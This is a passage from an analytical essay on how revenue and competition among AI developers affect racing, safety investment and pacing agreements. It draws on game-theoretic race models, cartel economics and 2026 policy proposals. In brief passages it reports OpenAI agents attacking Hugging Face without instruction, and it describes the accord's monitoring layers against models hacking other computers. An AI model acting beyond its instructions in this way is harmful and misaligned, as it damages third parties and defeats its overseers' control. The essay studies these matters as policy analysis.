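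Competition with China depends even less on sales. Chinese developers earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, so their revenue gives American companies little reason to hurry. A more plausible reason is that Chinese models are only months behind. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, and says it is committed to working with free societies to prevent this. A company with that motive would want to stay ahead of Chinese developers even if those developers sold nothing.

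Revenue probably explains more about how hard developers can race than about why they want to. It also influences which products they race to build. Even when benchmarks show that a model writes good software, developers need sales figures to know that coding agents can bring in billions of dollars a month.

### When growth slows or share prices fall

If revenue growth drives racing, developers should spend less when that growth slows. Anthropic instead bought extra computing in the third quarter of 2026, although its growth had slowed. But customers still wanted more than its existing contracts could supply, and its revenue was still growing very fast by ordinary standards. OpenAI's stall this autumn may be a better test, but companies plan their computing years ahead, so two flat months are too few to expect a change.

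Falling share prices could slow developers by making it more expensive to raise capital, pay researchers in shares or buy a company, as SpaceX bought Cursor. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but Anthropic, the best-known developer, still completed its record share sale in November. A company with weaker finances might have had more difficulty.

It is too early to know whether the fall in share prices will reduce spending on AI. Long contracts make existing commitments hard to cut, so any effect should appear first in the number and size of new ones. Venture funding also took years to respond to the crash of 1987, so high spending on computing this winter would be weak evidence that share prices don't affect it.

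### When revenue gives a leader room to wait

A company that is running out of money has to release something that will impress customers or investors, while a rich one can delay a model or give up some sales. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had enough cash and short-term investments to cover more than seven quarters of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate, even with no revenue.

Anthropic's founders can also resist shareholders who want faster growth, and few listed companies are better protected against pressure to put profit first. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic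 generally elects the majority of the board.

Anthropic has called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping them. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Its revenue has made it easier to afford to wait, but the fear that a rival would take the lead remains.

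Anthropic's computing contracts also make it harder for the company to wait. The contracts commit Anthropic to spending more each year, on average, than it now earns, so it needs either much higher sales or more money from investors. Its customers mostly pay by usage and can move much of their work as soon as a competitor offers a better model. A long delay could cut its revenue quickly while its computing bills kept rising.

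## What more competitors do to safety effort

Before releasing a model, a developer can spend time, staff and computing power on testing it, correcting its faults and preventing misuse. It could instead use those resources to release the model sooner or start on the next one. More competitors make speed more valuable, and in most models of AI races this makes developers less careful. In some, however, rivals give up, wait or compete on safety.

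### A race between AI teams

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

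A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its dislike of losing. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses a safety level of s. To win, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

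s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which it still wins, which is Δ ÷ e, or 1 if its lead is greater than e. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4. The runner-up could win only with a safety level below 0.2, and letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the runner-up. If e is 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

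Adding teams reduces safety because it shrinks the average lead. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, n teams divide that range into n + 1 gaps with the same average size. The lead is one of those gaps, so its average is 1/(n + 1). When e is 1, this is also the average safety level.

| Teams | Average safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 67% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 75% |
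| 4 | 1/5 | 80% |
| 5 | 1/6 | 83% |
| 10 | 1/11 | 91% |

The percentages are so high partly because the model assumes that a team without precautions always causes a disaster. How the risk changes as teams are added is more informative than the percentages themselves. Going from two teams to five adds 17 percentage points of risk, while going from five to ten adds only 8.

An entrant affects safety in this model only if it becomes one of the two most capable teams. Most neolabs are far from the top two, so they should have little effect on how careful the leaders are. But the leading developers are already so close in capability that the model would predict low safety even without new entrants.

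### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't even know that. Capability ranges from 0 to a maximum that can be greater than 1. Cutting all precautions improves a team's score by only 1, so when the maximum is high, capability matters much more than taking risks. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas, with e set to 0.5.

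| What teams know | Maximum of 1, two teams | Maximum of 1, five teams | Maximum of 6, two teams | Maximum of 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Extra teams make the race safer in one of these cases, when capability matters most and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take large risks in that case, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too, which is less likely with five teams than with two. When every team's capability is public, even a strong leader takes risks if a rival is close behind, and more teams make a close rival more likely.

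AI developers know a lot about each other's released models, because anyone can test them, but less about the models that rivals use internally. The AI race therefore probably falls between the last two rows, where extra teams usually increase the danger.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals often increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep advancing until they decide to stop. Neither goes beyond a certain point if each can see immediately that the other has stopped, but both may continue until disaster if they find out too slowly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), hiding new capabilities until release also makes it harder for companies to keep to a slower pace. Information about rivals is therefore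 less dangerous when companies can use it to check that others are holding back than when they can use it only to win.

### What a rival's revenue changes

Revenue is a poor measure of capability. Chinese developers earn far less than their models' performance would suggest, and rivals can judge capability faster and more accurately from benchmarks. Revenue is more useful for predicting how much computing power a company can afford in a year or two, and for estimating what the winner of the race would gain.

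A larger prize can raise e, the share of its possible earnings that a company loses if a rival wins. Suppose a company would earn $10 billion from a safe AI industry whoever wins, and another $10 billion if it wins itself. Losing costs it $10 billion out of $20 billion, so e is 0.5. If a rival's sales convince it that winning is worth an extra $30 billion, losing costs $30 billion out of $40 billion, and e rises to 0.75. A leader with a lead of 0.2 then has to reduce its safety level from 0.4 to about 0.27 to keep such a rival from overtaking it. Safety falls in this example even though no company has entered and nobody has learned anything about capability.

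But the sales could show that the market has room for several successful companies. If the company now expects $30 billion whoever wins, and still $10 billion more if it wins itself, e falls to 0.25. The same leader could then choose a safety level of 0.8. The effect of visible sales on safety therefore depends largely on whether the winner takes nearly all of the AI market.

An article in Lawfare argues that AI is not a winner-take-all market, because rivals quickly copy AI methods and few AI products become more useful as more people use them. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue, which supports this view. But developers may still race as if the winner will take everything, particularly if they expect automated research to give one of them a lasting advantage.

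*Racing to Ruin* also suggests a way to compare growing profits with growing danger. Suppose another month of progress would permanently raise a company's profits by 4% but carries a 3% chance of a disaster that would end all profits. If its rival's technology doesn't advance, the company does better to continue. At a 5% chance of disaster, it would stop. Fast profit growth can therefore lead a company to accept risks it would refuse in a slower market. Revenue growth is at best a rough guide to this incentive, since higher sales don't always bring higher profits.

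### Whether followers give up

In the original race model, the highest score always wins, so a small reduction in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. The more decisive the race, the less luck matters. A team whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 and a 98% chance at 20. Races are generally safer when they are less decisive, because cutting precautions then does little to improve a team's chance of winning.

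In this model, publishing capabilities leads rivals that turn out to be close to cut their precautions, but rivals that are far apart compete less because the follower has little hope of catching up. A large, visible lead can therefore improve safety. In one worked case, publication makes the race safer if decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous if it is higher. The model has only two competitors, so it can't show how a third would change the result.

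The competitors in the model are states, and Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate it with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, hoping to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The Americans instead built missiles faster. By 1961 they had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that proof of a real Soviet lead might have discouraged the Americans, but that merely believing they were behind encouraged them to take risks. An exaggerated revenue figure meant to deter rivals could likewise provoke them.

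Hostility also affects whether followers give up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, a moderately hostile follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But when hostility is high, a larger gap between them can increase the danger.

People who fall behind don't always become more careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a racing game. In each round, a player could choose "Safe" and advance one step, or "Unsafe" and advance one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied would have a setback. That chance could reach at most 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

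The experiment did not support its preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Players risked only their own payment, so the game shows more about the desire to catch up than about how people treat a shared danger.

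After falling behind, Inflection largely gave up, while Meta, which has profits from another business, tried again. A visible lead would therefore probably discourage neolabs more than it would discourage Google or Meta.

### More labs or a larger prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses one model to compare the effects of additional competitors and a larger prize. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. A slower race gives safety research more time to reduce that danger, but a lab that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize.

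Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risks of catastrophe. A lab accepts another month of delay only if its slower pace would, when applied to the whole industry, lower this hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future money. Each lab bears only its share of the danger it creates, so the formula multiplies r by N. The rest of the formula is the value of taking the prize from N − 1 rivals. It depends on κ, how much an earlier finish improves a lab's odds, and on π, the prize's share of the industry's total value.

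In Gan's main example, the prize is worth three times the business each lab keeps regardless of who wins. The last row of the table gives the formula's result for a prize twice as large.

| Labs | Prize, as a multiple of each lab's other business | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.050 | 28 months | 53% |
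| 3 | 3 | 0.083 | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.106 | 15 months | 81% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.108 | 15 months | 81% |

Doubling the prize has about the same effect as adding a fourth lab. In both cases, the labs stop serving customers and put all the computing power they can into becoming more capable. Revenue milestones that make established developers expect a much larger prize could therefore be as dangerous as a new frontier developer, even if nobody enters.

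Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is an illustrative judgment, so the differences between the rows are more useful than the levels. Gan also assumes that adding a lab does not increase the danger if everyone's pace stays the same. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, labs have less reason to speed up once there are more than three. Total risk still rises with each lab up to the fifth, the most Gan tested under this assumption, because there are more labs that could cause a catastrophe.

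In Gan's model, a fixed share of each lab's computing power goes to safety research, so labs can't cut it directly. When Gan raises that share from 5% to 25% for all three labs, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. The labs offset part of the benefit by using more of their remaining computing power to race. Similarly, a developer's models could become more dangerous even as its safety budget grew, if the models' capabilities advanced faster than the developer's understanding of them.

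Revenue also gives developers more money to spend on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. It finds that splitting the same total among more companies shifts spending toward speed and makes the race more dangerous. Giving each company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but the effect on danger depends on how many companies there are. Extra resources may improve safety when there are few companies, according to an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work.

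Above a critical number of companies, extra resources make the race more dangerous instead of less. Companies in such a crowded race would expect to lose from reaching the goal, but they continue because a catastrophe caused by someone else would hurt them just as much. High revenue could therefore make a field of three developers more careful but a field of ten more dangerous. The critical number depends on assumptions that nobody can yet measure, so the model doesn't show whether AI development today is above or below it.

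### When competition rewards caution

Customers will pay to avoid some kinds of AI failure. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use chatbots built on the same AI model. An agency loses business if its chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. Each agency can pay for extra safety training to prevent such mistakes, which lowers its costs and helps it take customers from the others. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize their joint profits.

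This result applies to companies that use AI models, not those that develop them. In the same analysis, the developer may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit in fees. Tsoy also limits the analysis to errors with fairly small effects and excludes catastrophes. A developer that competes for business customers has good reason to make its model reliable, but much less reason to prevent harm to people who never use it.

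CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that how a developer makes money may increase or reduce its users' demand for safety and security. Anthropic's early focus on business customers may therefore have made caution more profitable for it than for a company that mainly sells entertainment.

Competition can also make a company wait for a rival to discover the dangers. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two companies decide whether to release a possibly unsafe technology now or test it further. Releasing early shows whether the technology is safe and wins a larger market share. If the danger is fairly low, both companies may release too early. If it is somewhat higher, each may prefer to learn from the other's release, so fewer release early than would maximize their joint profits. If it is very high, neither releases early, with or without competition.

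Choi and colleagues also find that two companies are more likely to both release prematurely when their technologies are similar, so that both are likely to be safe or both unsafe. Entrants that copy the leaders' language models might therefore encourage early releases more than entrants with a different method, such as world models. Most recent neolabs have chosen a different method. However, learning from a rival's mistakes helps a company only if those mistakes can be corrected. Choi and colleagues assume that companies can withdraw an unsafe technology before it does further harm, which they can't do with an open-weight model.

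### Competition and quality in other fields

Structural biologists study the shapes of proteins, and the first to publish a structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used a public database that scores the quality of each structure objectively. Structures with more scientific potential attracted more competition, and researchers finished them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition was at least partly responsible.

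In the model that Hill and Stein tested, a promising project attracts more scientists, each of whom worries more about losing the race, so the most valuable projects are the most rushed. People fear a similar sequence in AI. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality protein structures produced since 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. AI developers might be more careful than biologists, however, because they can't fix a catastrophic failure later the way other scientists can correct a poor structure.

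Competition can also weaken a safety check that customers would rather avoid. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied garages that test vehicles for illegal levels of pollution. Drivers want their vehicles to pass, but the pollution harms other people. The data cover 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they failed.

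Garages have an especially strong reason to compete through leniency where rules restrict price competition. AI developers can cut prices, so the pressure on them may be weaker. But their customers, like garage customers, may prefer leniency, such as a model that refuses fewer requests, and leave other people to bear the consequences. The study applies even more closely to outside AI evaluators, because a strict evaluator may lose clients if developers can choose among several competing ones.

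These studies and the model of travel agencies both suggest that competition tends to improve the kinds of safety that paying customers notice and want. It is more likely to weaken precautions that delay a product or protect people other than the customer.

### What AI developers have changed

Two developers have policies that mention their rivals' behavior. One is OpenAI, which added a clause in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, the document that describes how it handles severe risks from its models. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the level of risk had changed, and that it would announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer.

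Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The revision dropped the commitment to do this regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic explained that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Competition was an important stated reason for the change, but Anthropic also cited the difficulty of measuring the risks and the lack of government action.

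Under both policies, the number of competitors can matter even if the newest ones are not in the lead. Suppose each developer's level of care is a random number between 0 and 1. The least careful of three developers then averages 0.25, and the least careful of five averages 0.17. If other developers lower their standards toward those of the least careful one, each entrant makes a low standard more likely. OpenAI's conditions limit this effect. The clause also shows that OpenAI wanted the option, not that it has used it.

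The role of competition is less certain in two cases of hurried safety work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release models quickly, while OpenAI attributed the shorter timelines to more efficient and automated testing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 as what it called an experimental release, but published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Competition could explain the delay, but so could a disagreement about when a model counts as released.

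Testing time is also an imperfect measure of care, since an automated test can find more faults in a day than a small team finds in a month. Better evidence would be the number of serious faults each developer missed before release, and whether that number rose when a rival was close. Developers don't publish enough for outsiders to make this comparison.

A safety failure is not necessarily evidence of racing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He reports that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents support his argument that safety methods are falling behind capabilities, but they don't show that OpenAI would have prevented the attack with fewer competitors.

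None of these changes can be traced to a rival's revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic referred to how others develop AI, not to how much they sell. The number of developers near the frontier also hardly changed in this period, so the cases are better evidence about the effects of rivalry than about adding more rivals.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) agrees that commercial competition can lead companies to neglect safety, but argues that it can also lead them to take more care, in a "Race to the Top". A successful company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and rivals adopt it because they don't want to lose researchers, customers or public approval. Rivals can also use the safety methods the company publishes.

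Hiring is his most specific example. When recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Competition for researchers could lead a rival to adopt a safety practice even if its managers care only about profit. Suppose the practice costs $50 million a year, and without it the company loses five researchers a year, each worth $20 million to it. If adopting the practice keeps them, the company gains a net $50 million a year. The argument is strongest for practices that researchers value highly and that cost little compared with the value of the researchers' work. More competitors could strengthen the effect by giving researchers more places to go.

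The spread of safety policies fits the argument. Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But governments were also pressing developers for such policies, particularly around the international AI safety summit Britain held in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was probably one cause among several.

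Anthropic's promise to pause is a harder test of the race to the top, because keeping it could have meant losing the company's place at the frontier. If hiring pressure were strong enough to spread such demanding commitments, rivals should have matched the promise. Anthropic weakened the promise, partly because it could not count on them to match it. The race to the top seems to work better at getting companies to publish policies and research than at getting them to slow down.

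Theoretical work is mixed on whether one company's restraint spreads. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if a company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. In Gan's main example, rivals don't react to a small slowdown by one lab and only partly follow a large one. Neither model includes the pressure from recruits that Amodei describes, so both may underestimate how far restraint spreads.

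Embedded evaluators offer a better test of his claim. These are outside experts with nearly the same access as employees, who check whether a developer is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to the practice in September 2026 and has since begun working with them. If the race to the top is strong, other developers should give evaluators similar access before a law requires it. The White House encouraged similar steps later that month, so adoption alone would not prove that other developers were following Anthropic's example. Recruits' reasons for accepting or rejecting offers would be more convincing evidence, especially if someone other than Anthropic collected them.

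Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over others but also accelerates the field. Even a successful race to the top has to make up for that acceleration. In Gan's figures, adding a fourth lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. As a rough estimate, the new lab's example would have to reduce the hazard at every lab, including its own, by about a sixth to bring the chance back to 75%. That seems possible if its methods are good and the other labs use them.

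Investors cite Anthropic's commercial success when they fund challengers, which makes the calculation less favorable. Anthropic's revenue gives it more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but may also increase the number of rivals.

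## Agreements on safety when new companies can enter

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers, researchers and its place at the frontier. If all developers agreed to slow down together, none would fall behind the others. But each could still gain by secretly breaking the agreement, and a company that never joined it could catch up. Visible revenue could make both problems worse by increasing the reward for getting ahead and attracting companies outside the agreement.

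### Why the number of companies matters

Of all agreements between competitors, economists know most about cartels, which keep prices high. Although a cartel harms customers and a safety agreement is meant to protect the public, both require companies to hold back when each could profit by breaking the agreement.

Suppose that n equal companies share a yearly profit of $12 billion by keeping to an agreement. A company that breaks it takes the whole $12 billion for one year. The others then stop cooperating, and competition removes everyone's profit for good. Let d be what a dollar of next year's profit is worth to a company today. Keeping the agreement is worth $12 billion ÷ n ÷ (1 − d), and breaking it is worth $12 billion, so companies keep it only if

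d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To keep cooperating, two companies need a d of at least 0.5, five need at least 0.8 and ten need at least 0.9. The threshold rises because each extra member reduces the share a company earns by cooperating, while a company that cheats can still take everything.

The result depends on strong assumptions: no other company can enter, a company that cheats wins the whole market, everyone notices the cheating after exactly one year, and cooperation never resumes. If companies could still make money after the agreement collapsed, they would have less to lose by cheating, and d would have to be higher.

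Fast-growing revenue raises both the amount a cheat can take today and the amount it gives up later. Suppose profits grow at a rate g every year, and there is a yearly chance p that an entrant arrives and destroys the agreement. The condition becomes

d × (1 + g) × (1 − p) ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The table shows how much risk of entry an agreement can survive if d is 0.8.

| Companies | Lowest d without growth or entry | Highest yearly chance of entry, no growth | Highest yearly chance of entry, 20% growth |
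|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 38% | 48% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 17% | 31% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.90 | Fails even without entry | 6% |

Steady growth makes an agreement easier to keep because the companies expect larger future profits. But growth may also attract entrants. For example, three companies with flat profits and a 10% chance of entry would keep their agreement, but they would break it if growth of 20% raised the chance of entry to 35%.

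Companies have more reason to break an agreement during a short boom than during steady growth. If three companies share $30 billion this year but expect only $12 billion a year afterwards, cooperating is worth $26 billion to each of them and cheating is worth $30 billion. AI developers who believe the next year or two will decide the race are in a similar position.

The year in these examples represents the time it takes to discover cheating. If a dollar a year from now is worth 80 cents today, an agreement can hold among at most two companies when cheating stays hidden for two years, five when it stays hidden for one year, and 18 when it stays hidden for three months. Better monitoring can therefore make up for a larger number of companies.

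A pacing agreement among AI developers is harder to monitor than most cartels. A cartel member that secretly cuts prices sells more, and its rivals eventually notice. A developer that broke a pacing agreement could use a new model in its own research for months without selling anything, so its rivals would learn little from its revenue. It might also gain a lead that the others could never close, and the threat of a return to racing wouldn't deter a company that expected to have won by the time racing resumed.

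AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that trusted outside assessments of each company's risks could let developers slow down gradually, each responding to the others. It also calls such an arrangement very fragile, because any one frontier company could restart the race.

### Experiments and real cartels

*Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), by Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler, reports an experiment on how the number of competing companies affects cooperation. People played the part of companies that repeatedly chose how much to produce, and they could not talk to each other. Pairs sometimes managed to restrict output and raise their profits. Groups of three mostly produced what theory predicts for companies that don't cooperate. Groups of four or five never cooperated successfully, and some produced so much that almost no profit was left.

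If the same were true of AI, the change from two developers to four would matter more than any later entry, and the frontier already has about four. But a later experiment by Miguel Fonseca and Normann found that talking raised profits in groups of every size, especially medium-sized ones. AI developers can talk, at least in public, so their prospects are probably better than the first experiment suggests. Both experiments involved small sums of money and no shared danger.

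Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the evidence on real cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). Cartels lasted about five years on average, but some collapsed within a year and others survived for decades. Cheating ended many of them, but they concluded that the biggest difficulties were new entrants and the need to renegotiate when market conditions changed. New entrants and changing market conditions are both common in AI.

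The most successful cartels watched their members closely and also made it harder for other companies to enter. Historians know more about cartels that left records or ended up in court, so these findings may not apply to all cartels. The finding about entry is a problem for anyone who wants AI developers to slow down together, because the measures that would make their agreement last could also protect them from competition.

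### Two industries that regulated themselves

American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its staff inspect every plant and share the results with the companies' chief executives. In 1987 the government closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then criticized the plant's owner to its board, and the owner's top executives left the following year. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought it worked because every company feared that an accident at one plant could close every plant.

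The chemical industry's program, Responsible Care, began in the late 1980s, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main American trade association had to accept its safety and environmental codes, but at first there were no independent checks on whether companies followed the codes, and the association didn't expel companies that fell short. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. They suggested that weak performers had joined to benefit from the program's reputation.

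Both industries feared that one company's disaster would damage the rest, so fear alone doesn't explain why one program worked and the other failed. The nuclear institute had inspectors, and a government regulator could close a plant. The institute also had little trouble with new entrants, because nobody can run an American reactor without a license, and most power companies at the time did not compete for customers. AI developers share the fear, but they compete fiercely, and new developers don't need a license.

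### What developers proposed in 2026

None of the year's main proposals has yet placed a legal limit on any developer's pace.

| Date | Proposal | Who has to comply | Who checks | Position of an entrant that has not signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Anthropic's call for an option to pause | Nobody yet | Developers would check one another, by methods still to come | Free until it is near the frontier |
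| July 28 | "Pacing the Frontier" statement | Nobody | Nobody | Free |
| September 12 | Amodei's three-step plan | Anthropic, for the first step | Embedded evaluators | Free unless governments act |
| September 29 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies, without legal force | Company staff, outside auditors and board members | Free unless the terms become law |
| November 30 | Amodei's five principles for a law | Anthropic, for a trial of one measure | Evaluators and government-approved testers | A law would cover it once it counted as a frontier company |

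In its June proposal, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It worried that otherwise a dishonest participant could "jump ahead in secret" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the proposal's conditions, which include several well-resourced developers in more than one country stopping on the same terms. Somebody would also have to decide what starts and ends a pause and who settles disputes, which Anthropic left open.

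Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic offered treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Under the best-known of these, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1987, inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 2,600 missiles. But China never joined and built many missiles of the banned type. When the United States left the treaty in 2019, it mainly blamed Russian violations, though American officials also complained that China was under no such limit. An agreement between two countries may fail, even if they inspect each other, when a third can arm freely.

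OpenAI made a similar proposal a few days after Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

The July statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) cites experts who say developers want neutral, government-backed verification because none of them can credibly slow down alone.

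The statement had 1,224 signers by the next day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By one estimate that Mowshowitz quotes, the signers made up about a tenth of Anthropic's staff but only 2% to 3% of the staff at OpenAI and Google. The chief scientists of two newer companies, Thinking Machines and Inherent, also signed. Some potential entrants evidently share the leaders' worries, though xAI was notably absent.

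Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the signers want different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that developers must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. His colleague Dean Ball had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. These differences matter little in a request for tools, but they would make it hard to agree on a limit to the pace of development.

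In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would admit outside evaluators, developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian countries. Anthropic adopted only the first step on its own. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon responded favorably.

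### The White House Accord

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

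The accord is two pages long. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- systems that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including any attempt to hack other computers
- an internal team that tests whether those systems work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

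The signers also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Breaking the accord, which Trump called morally binding, currently carries no penalty.

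The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so signing it did not require any company to give up a lead. That may be why six rivals could agree within weeks of Amodei's essay. New entrants also threaten the accord less than they would threaten a speed limit, because a company that audits its models loses less to a rival than one that stops training them. No neolab or Chinese developer signed. Nvidia's signature could matter more for future entrants than the other five, because nearly all entrants need Nvidia's chips, but the accord doesn't commit Nvidia to sell only to companies that follow the rules.

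### The November proposals

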